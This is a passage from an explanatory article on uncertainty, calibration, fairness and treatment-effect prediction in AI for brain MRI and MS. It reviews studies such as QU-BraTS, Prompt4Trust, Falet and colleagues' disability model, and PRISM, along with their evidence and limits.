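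The winning team, SCAN, exposed a flaw in the score. It had trained its network to estimate, at each voxel, the probability that the network's own label was wrong. The team then found that it scored better if it treated every positive prediction as certain and kept the uncertainty only for negative ones. A method that does this never discards a correct tumour voxel, so AUC2 is zero and a third of the score is perfect. However, false positives also stay in at every threshold. In one test patient, SCAN's network wrongly labelled tumour inside the ventricles, and filtering could not remove it. An uncertainty map helped to correct this sort of error in the experiments Arbel's group ran with paired networks.

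Mehta and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest replacing the Dice curve with two others, one for precision (the share of predicted tumour that is real) and one for recall (the share of real tumour that the network finds). A method that marks all its positive predictions as certain would then score lower for the false ones. They also point out that each team used its own segmentation network, so the ranking can't fully separate good uncertainty estimates from good segmentation. When they compared six ways of estimating uncertainty, including dropout and ensembles, on one type of network, none was clearly best.

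A newer evaluation from outside the group also found no single best method. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, trained a network on 1,466 glioma patients and tested it on 236. It outlines the tumour and also predicts its grade and two genetic changes that guide treatment, IDH mutation and 1p/19q co-deletion. They scored whole patients instead of voxels, and counted an outline as an error if its Dice was 0.7 or lower. These are the results with Monte Carlo dropout:

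| Task | Error rate | Chance that an error has higher uncertainty than a correct case | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour outline | 17% | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 1p/19q co-deletion | 10% | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Tumour grade | 29% | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| IDH mutation | 18% | 0.73 | 0.42 |

A value of 0.5 in the third column would be no better than chance. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged cases that are errors, averaged over possible cut-offs, and random flagging would give a value equal to the error rate. For tumour outlines, flagging by uncertainty catches errors well and wastes little of the reviewer's time. For IDH mutation, it does better than chance, but typically more than half of the flagged cases would be correct predictions. Ensembles gave similar results, with third-column values across all the methods of 0.94 to 0.96 for outlines and 0.72 to 0.73 for IDH.

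The result for outlines also depended on where Mosquera Rojas and colleagues measured the uncertainty. It was closely related to Dice when averaged over the predicted tumour, but had almost no relation to Dice when averaged over the whole brain, presumably because the easy healthy tissue dominated the average.

### Calibration and patient groups

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers usually measure it with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If a model is 90% confident in 100 predictions and gets 70 right, the error is 0.20.

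Good calibration does not guarantee that a model's confidence helps to find its errors. A model that is 80% confident about every patient and right about 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to tell which patients it got wrong.

An overall calibration error can also hide poor calibration within a group. Suppose that model sees 80 younger patients and 20 older ones, and is right for 68 of the younger (85%) and 12 of the older (60%). It is right for 80 of the 100 patients, which matches its 80% confidence, so the overall calibration error is zero. But for the older patients, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

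In *Mitigating Calibration Bias Without Fixed Attribute Grouping for Improved Fairness* (Shui, Szeto et al., 2023), Arbel's group used trial scans from 602 people with relapsing-remitting MS to predict whether each would have new lesion activity two years later. An ordinary network was well calibrated overall and for patients under 50, but clearly overconfident for those aged 50 and over.

Their remedy does not need to know anyone's age or sex during training. It has two stages:

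1. Train an ordinary network and calculate, for each training patient, the gap between its confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if wrong). Sort the patients into four clusters by the size of the gap.
2. Train a new network in which every cluster counts equally, using the focal loss, −(1 − p)³ log p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer.

Confident mistakes have the largest gaps and fall into a small cluster, so weighting the clusters equally gives each of these mistakes more weight. The focal loss discourages overconfidence because (1 − p)³ is only 0.001 at p = 0.9, so raising the probability further barely lowers the loss.

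Shui and colleagues judged the method by its results for the worse-off group. With MS patients split by sex, calibration error fell by around 8% and prediction performance by around 2%. On HAM10000, a public set of 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, calibration error fell by 4% and performance by 2%. The new method also largely corrected the overconfidence for older MS patients, which three existing methods for reducing bias failed to do. However, only 30% of the MS patients, about 180 people, were in the test set, and splitting them by age and then by confidence leaves few in each bin.

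Methods that make accuracy fairer can make uncertainty less fair, as Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, showed. They measured the difference in performance between two groups, then removed the most uncertain predictions and measured it again. If the uncertainty is fair, the difference should shrink, because the model should be less certain about the group for which it makes more mistakes. They used three datasets:

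- about 25,000 photographs of skin lesions, from patients under 60 or aged 60 and over
- scans of 260 high-grade gliomas, 206 with a large enhancing tumour and 54 with a small one
- scans of 865 people from an Alzheimer's study, under 70 or aged 70 and over

On skin lesions, an ordinary network was less accurate for one age group, but filtering out uncertain predictions narrowed the difference. Training on equal numbers from both groups reduced the initial difference but lowered accuracy for both. Filtering then widened the difference, because the balanced network was making confident mistakes about one of the groups. The same happened with whole-tumour outlines and both Alzheimer's test scores. A second remedy, which gives extra weight in training to the group with the larger errors, worked best for the Alzheimer's scores but did not produce fair uncertainty on skin lesions or tumours.

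Some of the damage could come from the smaller training set rather than from balancing itself. Mehta, Shui and Arbel discarded data to get equal groups, so the balanced tumour network trained on 60 patients instead of 198. They also grouped the tumour patients by tumour size, which is not a demographic attribute. They chose it because performance clearly differed by size, after a split by imaging centre had shown no bias.

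So the uncertainty estimates are not equally useful for every group, and the available fixes work on only some tasks. This falls short of Arbel's standard in the ECTRIMS article that models have to work "not only for the majority of people, but for everyone".

### Language models that state their confidence

Multimodal large language models, the kind behind chatbots that accept images, can answer a question about a scan and give a confidence level in words or numbers. In 2025 the group began to test whether that confidence indicates how likely the answer is to be correct.

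Kriz, Janes and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt4Trust*, tried to improve it without changing the model that answers. They trained a second, smaller model to read each question and write an extra instruction to go with it. Training used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the stated confidence p:

- log p if the answer is right
- log(1 − p) − 1 if the answer is wrong

At 90% confidence, a right answer scores −0.1 and a wrong one −3.3. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer scores only −1.1. The scores for wrong answers include an extra −1 whatever the confidence, so for a given answer the best policy is still to state the true chance of being right. The extra penalty strengthens the incentive to answer correctly, though Kriz and colleagues present it as a guard against overconfidence.

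They tested the method on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about images from medical papers, using a small model with two billion parameters. Calibration error fell from 0.517 to 0.163, while a fixed instruction not to be overconfident reduced it only to 0.493. Accuracy rose from 40.4% to 45.95%, but much of that gain came from formatting, because answers the software could not read counted as wrong and their number fell from 197 to 29. Among readable answers, accuracy rose only from about 45% to 47%. The better calibration is the more important result, but the model still gets more than half the questions wrong and is a long way from clinical use.

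Shen, Szeto and colleagues, in *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness*, looked at patient groups. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, four labelled examples and a new image to classify, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. They then corrected the confidence with a method called CALIN, which involves giving the model the same question without an image. The model should then favour neither answer, so any preference is a bias. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 without an image, CALIN's basic formula changes a probability of 0.7 with an image to 0.5, and one of 0.9 to about 0.72. The full method also repeats the question for each group ("a male", for example) and combines the two corrections.

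The table shows results before and after the correction, in percentage points. The gaps are differences in calibration error between men and women, and between patients under 60 and those 60 and over.

| Task | Calibration error | Gap by sex | Gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, from photographs of the retina | 19.1 → 6.0 | 4.8 → 1.5 | 19.4 → 9.5 |
| Skin cancer | 23.7 → 2.7 | 5.0 → 4.4 | 30.3 → 3.1 |
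| Fluid around the lungs, from X-rays | 28.1 → 17.1 | 4.9 → 3.7 | 23.3 → 1.6 |

Before the correction, calibration differed far more by age than by sex, as it had for the overconfident MS network. CALIN removed most of the age gap in two of the three tasks. On the X-rays, however, calibration error was still 17 points afterwards. The confidence there was fairer, in that it was about equally unreliable for both age groups, but it was still not safe to rely on.

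Unlike the tests above, *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Arbel's group, mainly used brain scans. Eight open-weight models were shown 3,888 single brain MRI slices, from glioma patients after treatment and from healthy volunteers, and asked whether each slice contained a tumour or other gross abnormality. The researchers then looked for a confidence threshold above which a clinic could safely accept a model's answer.

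For the glioma patients, no threshold kept any model's errors to 5%. With 10% errors allowed, the best model could handle 24.4% of the slices and the others at most 2.5%. MedGemma-4B, a model adapted for medicine, had an average stated confidence of 95% but missed more than half of the lesions. The best model, Gemma-4-12B, was about 97% confident when it reported a tumour and about 90% confident when it reported none, whether or not it was right, so its confidence gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct.

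Recalibration can't repair this, because it rescales the numbers without changing their order, and a threshold depends only on the order. The results also depend on who is tested. On the healthy volunteers, two models met an error target without referring any slices to a clinician, but they were among the worst at finding tumours in the glioma patients. A model that nearly always answers "no tumour" will make few errors if nobody in the test has one. The test included none of the leading commercial models and showed only one slice at a time, so stronger systems with full scans may do better. But it is still strong evidence against trusting a stated confidence that nobody has checked on the relevant patients.

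### Whether clinicians decide better

All the experiments above compare a model's uncertainty with reference labels. None compares clinicians' decisions with and without the uncertainty. The QU-BraTS score comes closest, since it treats flagging a correct voxel as a waste of a reviewer's effort, but this is an assumption about reviewers' work, not a measurement of it.

A study at the University of California, San Francisco, involved clinicians, though not as decision-makers. According to ICT&health's *AI uncertainty maps could improve brain tumor monitoring* (2026), researchers there trained a network on 1,655 scans of meningiomas, the most common type of primary brain tumour. On 68 test scans, the areas where the network was uncertain corresponded well to areas that neuroradiologists had marked as ambiguous. This suggests that the uncertainty maps would make sense to a specialist, but they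 may add little if the specialist already knows that those areas are difficult.

In the 2019 talk, Arbel said that an industrial partner had saved time and money and improved its analysis of treatments by using her group's software. According to Ridley's account, this was the group's lesion-detection software, which was already part of the partner's commercial system. Arbel presented the uncertainty estimates from deep networks separately, as something the group had "explored". The evidence from the SPRINT-MS trial also concerns lesion detection, since the experts were checking proposed lesions, not reading uncertainty maps.

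An uncertainty map that directs attention to doubtful areas may help a clinician catch errors there, but it may also lead the clinician to look less carefully everywhere else. Confident errors, such as SCAN's tumour in the ventricles or the overconfident predictions for older MS patients, would then be harder to catch. A reader study could measure both effects by having the same clinicians review comparable scans with and without the map, recording how long they take and counting the errors they miss in confident and uncertain areas separately.

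Arbel doesn't treat a model's confidence as sufficient. She told ECTRIMS that clinicians also "need to understand how the model arrived at its decision", and her group has built image-based checks for misleading cues to help explain those decisions.

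## Predicting how a patient would respond to treatment

A neurologist deciding whether to prescribe a drug for someone with MS would like to know how that person would fare with it and without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. If Y(1) is a patient's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it, the individual treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and the other outcome (the counterfactual) never happens. Trying one option and then the other wouldn't reveal it either, since the disease will have changed in the meantime.

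What a model can estimate is the average effect among patients with the same features x, such as age, disability and lesions:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Randomised trials make this possible because chance decides who gets the drug. Treated and untreated patients with the same features then differ, on average, only in their treatment, so

τ(x) = E[Y | X = x, treated] − E[Y | X = x, untreated]

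If 50 trial patients with similar scans took a drug and averaged one new lesion, while 50 others took a placebo and averaged three, the drug's estimated effect would be −2 lesions. Outside a trial, doctors may give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so the same subtraction would mix the drug's effect with the severity of the disease.

Arbel's group often calls τ(x) the individual treatment effect, but it is still an average, and two patients with identical features may respond differently.

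### Who benefits most from a drug

In *Estimating individual treatment effect on disability progression in multiple sclerosis*, Falet, Durso-Finley and colleagues (2022) pooled data from six trials with 3,830 patients. Their model's inputs were 19 measurements from the start of each trial, including age, disability scores, walking speed, lesion volume and brain volume, but not the scans themselves. The network has a shared layer followed by a separate "head" for each treatment, and each head is trained only on patients who received that treatment. The estimated effect of a drug on a new patient is the drug head's prediction minus the placebo head's. The final model averages several such networks.

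The outcome was the yearly change on the Expanded Disability Status Scale (EDSS), which runs from 0 (no disability) to 10 (death). Falet and colleagues first trained the network on 2,520 people with relapsing-remitting MS. They then adapted it to primary progressive MS, in which disability worsens steadily from the start, using 695 people who had taken a placebo or one of two similar antibodies, ocrelizumab and rituximab. For testing, they held back 297 patients from the antibody trials and all 318 from a trial of laquinimod, a drug that works differently.

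They ranked the test patients by predicted benefit and compared how quickly disability progressed on the drug and on the placebo. The table gives hazard ratios with 95% intervals. A ratio of 0.5 means patients on the drug progressed at half the rate of those on the placebo.

| Test patients | Ocrelizumab or rituximab | Laquinimod |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 (0.48–1.15) | 0.67 (0.37–1.20) |
| Top half by predicted benefit | 0.49 (0.27–0.91) | 0.49 (0.22–1.11) |
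| Top 30% | 0.36 (0.17–0.79) | 0.34 (0.13–0.87) |
| Bottom half | 1.11 (0.60–2.05) | 0.95 (0.39–2.28) |

This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because it uses real outcomes in patients the model had not trained on. But the intervals are wide, and a rough calculation from them gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between the top and bottom halves on the antibodies, and about 0.04 for the top 30% against the rest.

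The laquinimod result suggests that the model partly learned to identify patients who will get worse soon, and who therefore have the most to gain from any drug that works. A network that predicted only how fast patients would progress on a placebo also ranked them fairly well. It scored 0.041 for the antibodies, compared with 0.057 for the full model (higher is better). Simply dividing lesion volume by years since the first symptoms scored 0.043.

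Falet and colleagues propose using the model to choose patients for early trials. They estimate that a two-year trial of a similar antibody would need 1,374 unselected patients, but only 245 if it enrolled the top half of 490 people screened. That estimate assumes the true hazard ratio is 0.49. If it were 0.91, the upper end of the interval, even 1,374 patients would be too few.

### Predicting lesions from the scan itself

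Durso-Finley, Falet and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Prediction of Future Lesion Activity and Treatment Effect in Multiple Sclerosis*, gave a network five MRI sequences from before treatment, maps of existing lesions, and the patient's age, sex and EDSS score. Its 3D convolutional layers extracted features from the scan, and five output heads, one for placebo and one for each of four drugs, predicted the number of new or enlarging T2 lesions in the second year. The data came from 1,817 people with relapsing-remitting MS in four trials. The researchers rotated the patients through training and test sets, so each prediction came from networks that had not trained on that patient.

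For patients on the placebo, the network's mean squared error in the logarithm of the lesion count was 0.67, compared with 1.27 for predicting the same average for everyone. The improvement was smaller for laquinimod, with an error of 1.06 compared with 1.31. For ocrelizumab, the network did no better than predicting the average, because almost nobody on that drug had new lesions.

To check the predicted effects, Durso-Finley and colleagues split patients into thirds by predicted benefit and compared actual lesion counts on each drug with those on the placebo. For all four drugs, the top third had a significantly larger reduction in lesions than the bottom third. Laquinimod had failed in its trial as a whole but seemed to help the top third more, although the middle and bottom thirds were indistinguishable (p = 0.89).

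Some of these comparisons weren't randomised. The ocrelizumab patients, and those on interferon injected under the skin, came from two trials with no placebo group, so the network had to compare them with placebo patients from the other two trials. The four trials had similar entry criteria, and the network can adjust for the features it receives, but not for differences nobody recorded. Durso-Finley and colleagues also say that suppressing lesions may have only a modest effect on long-term disability.

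### Why an effect is harder to be sure about than an outcome

The next version, described in *Improving Image-Based Precision Medicine with Uncertainty-Aware Causal Models* (Durso-Finley, Falet and colleagues, 2023), added uncertainty estimates. Instead of a single number, each head predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution for the logarithm of the lesion count. The group trained and tested it on 2,389 patients from the same four trials, now with five drugs and a placebo. The mean squared error was 0.59 overall, ranging from 0.04 on ocrelizumab to 0.95 on laquinimod, and it fell when the researchers excluded the patients with the largest predicted variance.

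That check works for outcomes because every patient has one. The variance of an effect is different:

Var[Y(1) − Y(0)] = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

A trial can estimate σ₁ and σ₀, the standard deviations of the outcomes with and without the drug. But it can't estimate ρ, the correlation between the two outcomes among patients with the same features, because no patient's outcome is observed both with and without the drug. Randomisation doesn't solve this, as *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) points out, and neither does a larger trial.

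For example, suppose a drug should reduce a patient's new lesions by 2, and each outcome has a standard deviation of 2. If the outcomes are jointly normal, the chance that the drug helps this patient depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of the effect | Chance of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4.0 | 69% |
| 0 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 94% |

If each outcome is normally distributed but the link between them can take any form, the chance of benefit could range from 38% to 100%. At the low end, 62% of such patients would do slightly worse on the drug and 38% would do much better. A trial would produce the same data anywhere in this range. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) presents a method for estimating limits of this kind, called Makarov bounds, instead of a single figure.

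The 2023 model assumes that the two outcomes are independent (ρ = 0) and adds their variances. This is probably wrong for most patients. Someone with an unusually aggressive form of the disease will tend to have more lesions with or without the drug, which makes the correlation positive. *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects* (2025) argues that the correlation is often large, and *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) reports that it was positive in every one of more than 30 real datasets and typically above 0.5. These figures must rely on some stand-in for the missing outcome. If they are roughly right, the model is too cautious when it expects a benefit. In the example above, it would report 76% when the true figure might be 84% or more.

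How much this matters depends on how the predictions are used. Durso-Finley and colleagues tested one rule that recommends laquinimod if the patient is likely to have fewer than two new lesions on it. This rule involves only one outcome, so it doesn't depend on ρ. Patients who met a stricter threshold more often had fewer than two new lesions. Choosing patients for a trial doesn't depend on ρ either, because a trial compares different people, whose outcomes are independent. A rule based on the chance of benefit does depend on ρ. As the group raised the required chance, the actual difference between laquinimod and placebo patients grew, so the ranking seems useful even if the predicted probabilities are inaccurate.

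The researchers also calculated upper and lower bounds on the error of the predicted effects, and both fell as the predicted uncertainty fell. The lower bound is weak evidence because it is the squared difference between the average actual and average predicted effects. It is zero whenever those averages agree, even if the prediction for every patient is wrong.

### Disability over time

Durso-Finley, Barile and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Temporal Prediction of Continuous Disease Trajectories and Treatment Effects*, moved from a single date to a continuous course. They used a neural stochastic differential equation, which describes how a patient's state Z changes from moment to moment:

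dZ/dt = f(Z, treatment) + g(Z, treatment) × random noise

Z is a list of numbers that one network computes from a FLAIR scan and clinical data at the start of the trial. A second network, f, sets the direction in which Z tends to move, and a third, g, sets the size of the random noise. A fourth converts Z into an EDSS score at any chosen time. Running the equation 30 times with different noise gives 30 possible courses, and their spread measures the uncertainty. Repeating this with the treatment changed gives the counterfactual courses.

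The data came from six trials with more than 3,600 patients, seven drugs and follow-up to 96 weeks. The model's mean squared error was 0.575, which corresponds to a typical error of about three-quarters of an EDSS point. An older type of sequence network scored 0.662, and a network without a time component scored 0.674. The improvement was largest in a trial of secondary progressive MS, in which steady worsening follows an earlier relapsing phase. For placebo patients in that trial, the error fell from 0.675 with the sequence network to 0.358, while for relapsing-remitting placebo patients it fell only from 0.696 to 0.655. These comparisons omit the simplest forecast, that a patient's score will not change. That forecast could be hard to beat over two years, since even the progressive patients in Falet and colleagues' data worsened by only 0.2 to 0.4 points a year on average.

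The evidence on treatment effects is weaker than in the 2022 papers. Durso-Finley and colleagues sorted patients by predicted benefit and found a clear gap between responders and non-responders, but they calculated it from predicted EDSS changes, not observed ones. Because they sorted patients by predicted benefit, this gap would appear whether or not the model is right.

Davidson nevertheless reports that this model can identify groups of patients who responded well to drugs that failed on average. Arbel is more careful in that 2026 profile, saying that instead of giving all patients the same drug, AI that combines scans with other data "has the potential to match them to their optimal treatment". The best support for this so far is Falet and colleagues' ranking of patients by how much they gain from one type of drug over a placebo. Matching would also require showing that the model can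 identify which of several drugs is best for a given person.

### Maps of future lesions

A diffusion model from the group generates maps of where new lesions might appear. Favero, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Spatio-Temporal Conditional Diffusion Models for Forecasting Future Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Masks*, used MRIs from 2,131 patients on five drugs or a placebo. They first trained the model to generate typical lesion maps for each treatment, then added a second network that guides this process with the patient's own scans from the start of the trial and from week 48. The model generates a map of the new and enlarging lesions expected between weeks 48 and 96, and repeated runs give different plausible maps.

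The next table shows how well the maps predicted whether a test patient would have any new lesions, and how many. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a patient who goes on to have new lesions above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns give the mean squared error in the logarithm of the count.

| Treatment | AUC | Error of the model | Error when predicting the average |
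|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.83 | 1.54 | 1.78 |
| Laquinimod | 0.66 | 1.16 | 1.62 |
| Interferon into muscle | 0.54 | 1.09 | 1.78 |
| Interferon under the skin | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Dimethyl fumarate | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Ocrelizumab | 0.87 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

Only a tenth of the patients were in the test set, so these figures are rough. The high AUC for ocrelizumab probably depends on about one patient, since only 1.5% of the training patients on that drug had new lesions in the second year. On placebo, the model's error was only 13% lower than the error from predicting the average, while the 2022 network, which predicts counts directly, cut the error by nearly half. The patients and baselines differ, but predicting a map seems to be an indirect way to get a count.

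The map adds the location of future lesions. The model predicted whether new lesions would appear in the white matter with a balanced accuracy of 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5, and its result for the cortex was similar. But the model was compared with random guesses that matched how often lesions occur in each region. New MS lesions tend to appear in certain places in all patients, so a tougher test is whether a patient's scan improves on predictions from a map of the usual sites. Favero and colleagues give only a few example images of the counterfactual maps, which show one patient's future lesions under several drugs.

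Akhavan Aghdam, Mittal and colleagues (2026) at the University of Alabama ran that tougher test on their own networks in *FORESEE-MS*. They built an atlas of where new lesions had appeared in the training patients and compared it with five networks that received each patient's first FLAIR scan. In this study of 39 people, the atlas had an AUC of 0.75 for individual voxels and the networks had 0.64 to 0.68, although none of these differences was statistically clear. When each method marked the 20% of a patient's brain it rated riskiest, two of the networks captured 66% and 67% of the future lesion voxels, against 57% for the atlas. Most comparisons of this type were also inconclusive, and the networks may have gained by marking existing lesions.

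This doesn't refute Favero and colleagues' diffusion model, which was trained on about 1,700 patients and also used treatment and a second scan. But an atlas made from about 31 people matched five networks on at least one measure, so the diffusion model should also be compared with an atlas before anyone credits it with predicting a particular patient's lesion sites.

### Altered images that expose misleading cues

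The group also uses counterfactual images to find out what a classifier relies on. If most of the sick patients in a training set have pacemakers, a network can score well by detecting pacemakers. In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) trained a generator to change an image as little as possible while switching a classifier's output from "sick" to "healthy". Subtracting the new image from the original shows what changed. If the pacemaker has vanished and the lungs look the same, the classifier was relying on the pacemaker.

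They measured this with a separate detector, d, trained to recognise the misleading cue:

Spurious Correlation Latching Score = |d(original) − d(altered)|

If the detector gives a pacemaker a probability of 0.95 before the change and 0.10 after it, the score is 0.85, a poor result. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two sets of chest X-rays. In the first, the disease was pneumonia and the cue was a black dot added to most of the sick patients' images. The second showed fluid around the lungs, with real medical devices as the cue. An ordinary classifier scored 0.80 on the first set and 0.76 on the second. A classifier trained to do well on every subgroup, including sick patients without the cue and healthy patients with it, scored 0.12 and 0.22. Standard measures of image quality barely differed between the two classifiers, so they would not have revealed the problem. However, both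 the subgroup training and the score require someone to know the cue in advance and label it.

*PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) works from a written instruction instead. It further trains the image generator Stable Diffusion on CheXpert, a public set of more than 200,000 chest X-rays, so that the generator can remove a device or a disease. Researchers can then test a classifier directly by removing a device from an image and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. In one example, the original classifier still reported a device after PRISM had removed it, probably because the classifier had learned to associate devices with fluid around the lungs. Adding PRISM's images to the training set raised accuracy for that condition from 80% to 88%.

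PRISM has learned misleading associations of its own. When prompted to remove an enlarged heart from an image, it also removed the pacemaker, and in one case removing devices made the patient look more female. A user could mistake these unintended changes for signs of disease. Davidson's profile describes PRISM as analysing a patient's MRI, but all the paper's experiments used chest X-rays, so they do not show that it works on brain scans.

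Davidson also reports that Arbel is exploring AI agents, systems that plan, act and learn from feedback. *AURA* (Fathi, Kumar and Arbel, 2025) describes an early example, an agent for chest X-rays. The agent's language model runs tools such as PRISM, generates up to five altered images and picks the one that best removes the disease while keeping the rest of the image intact.
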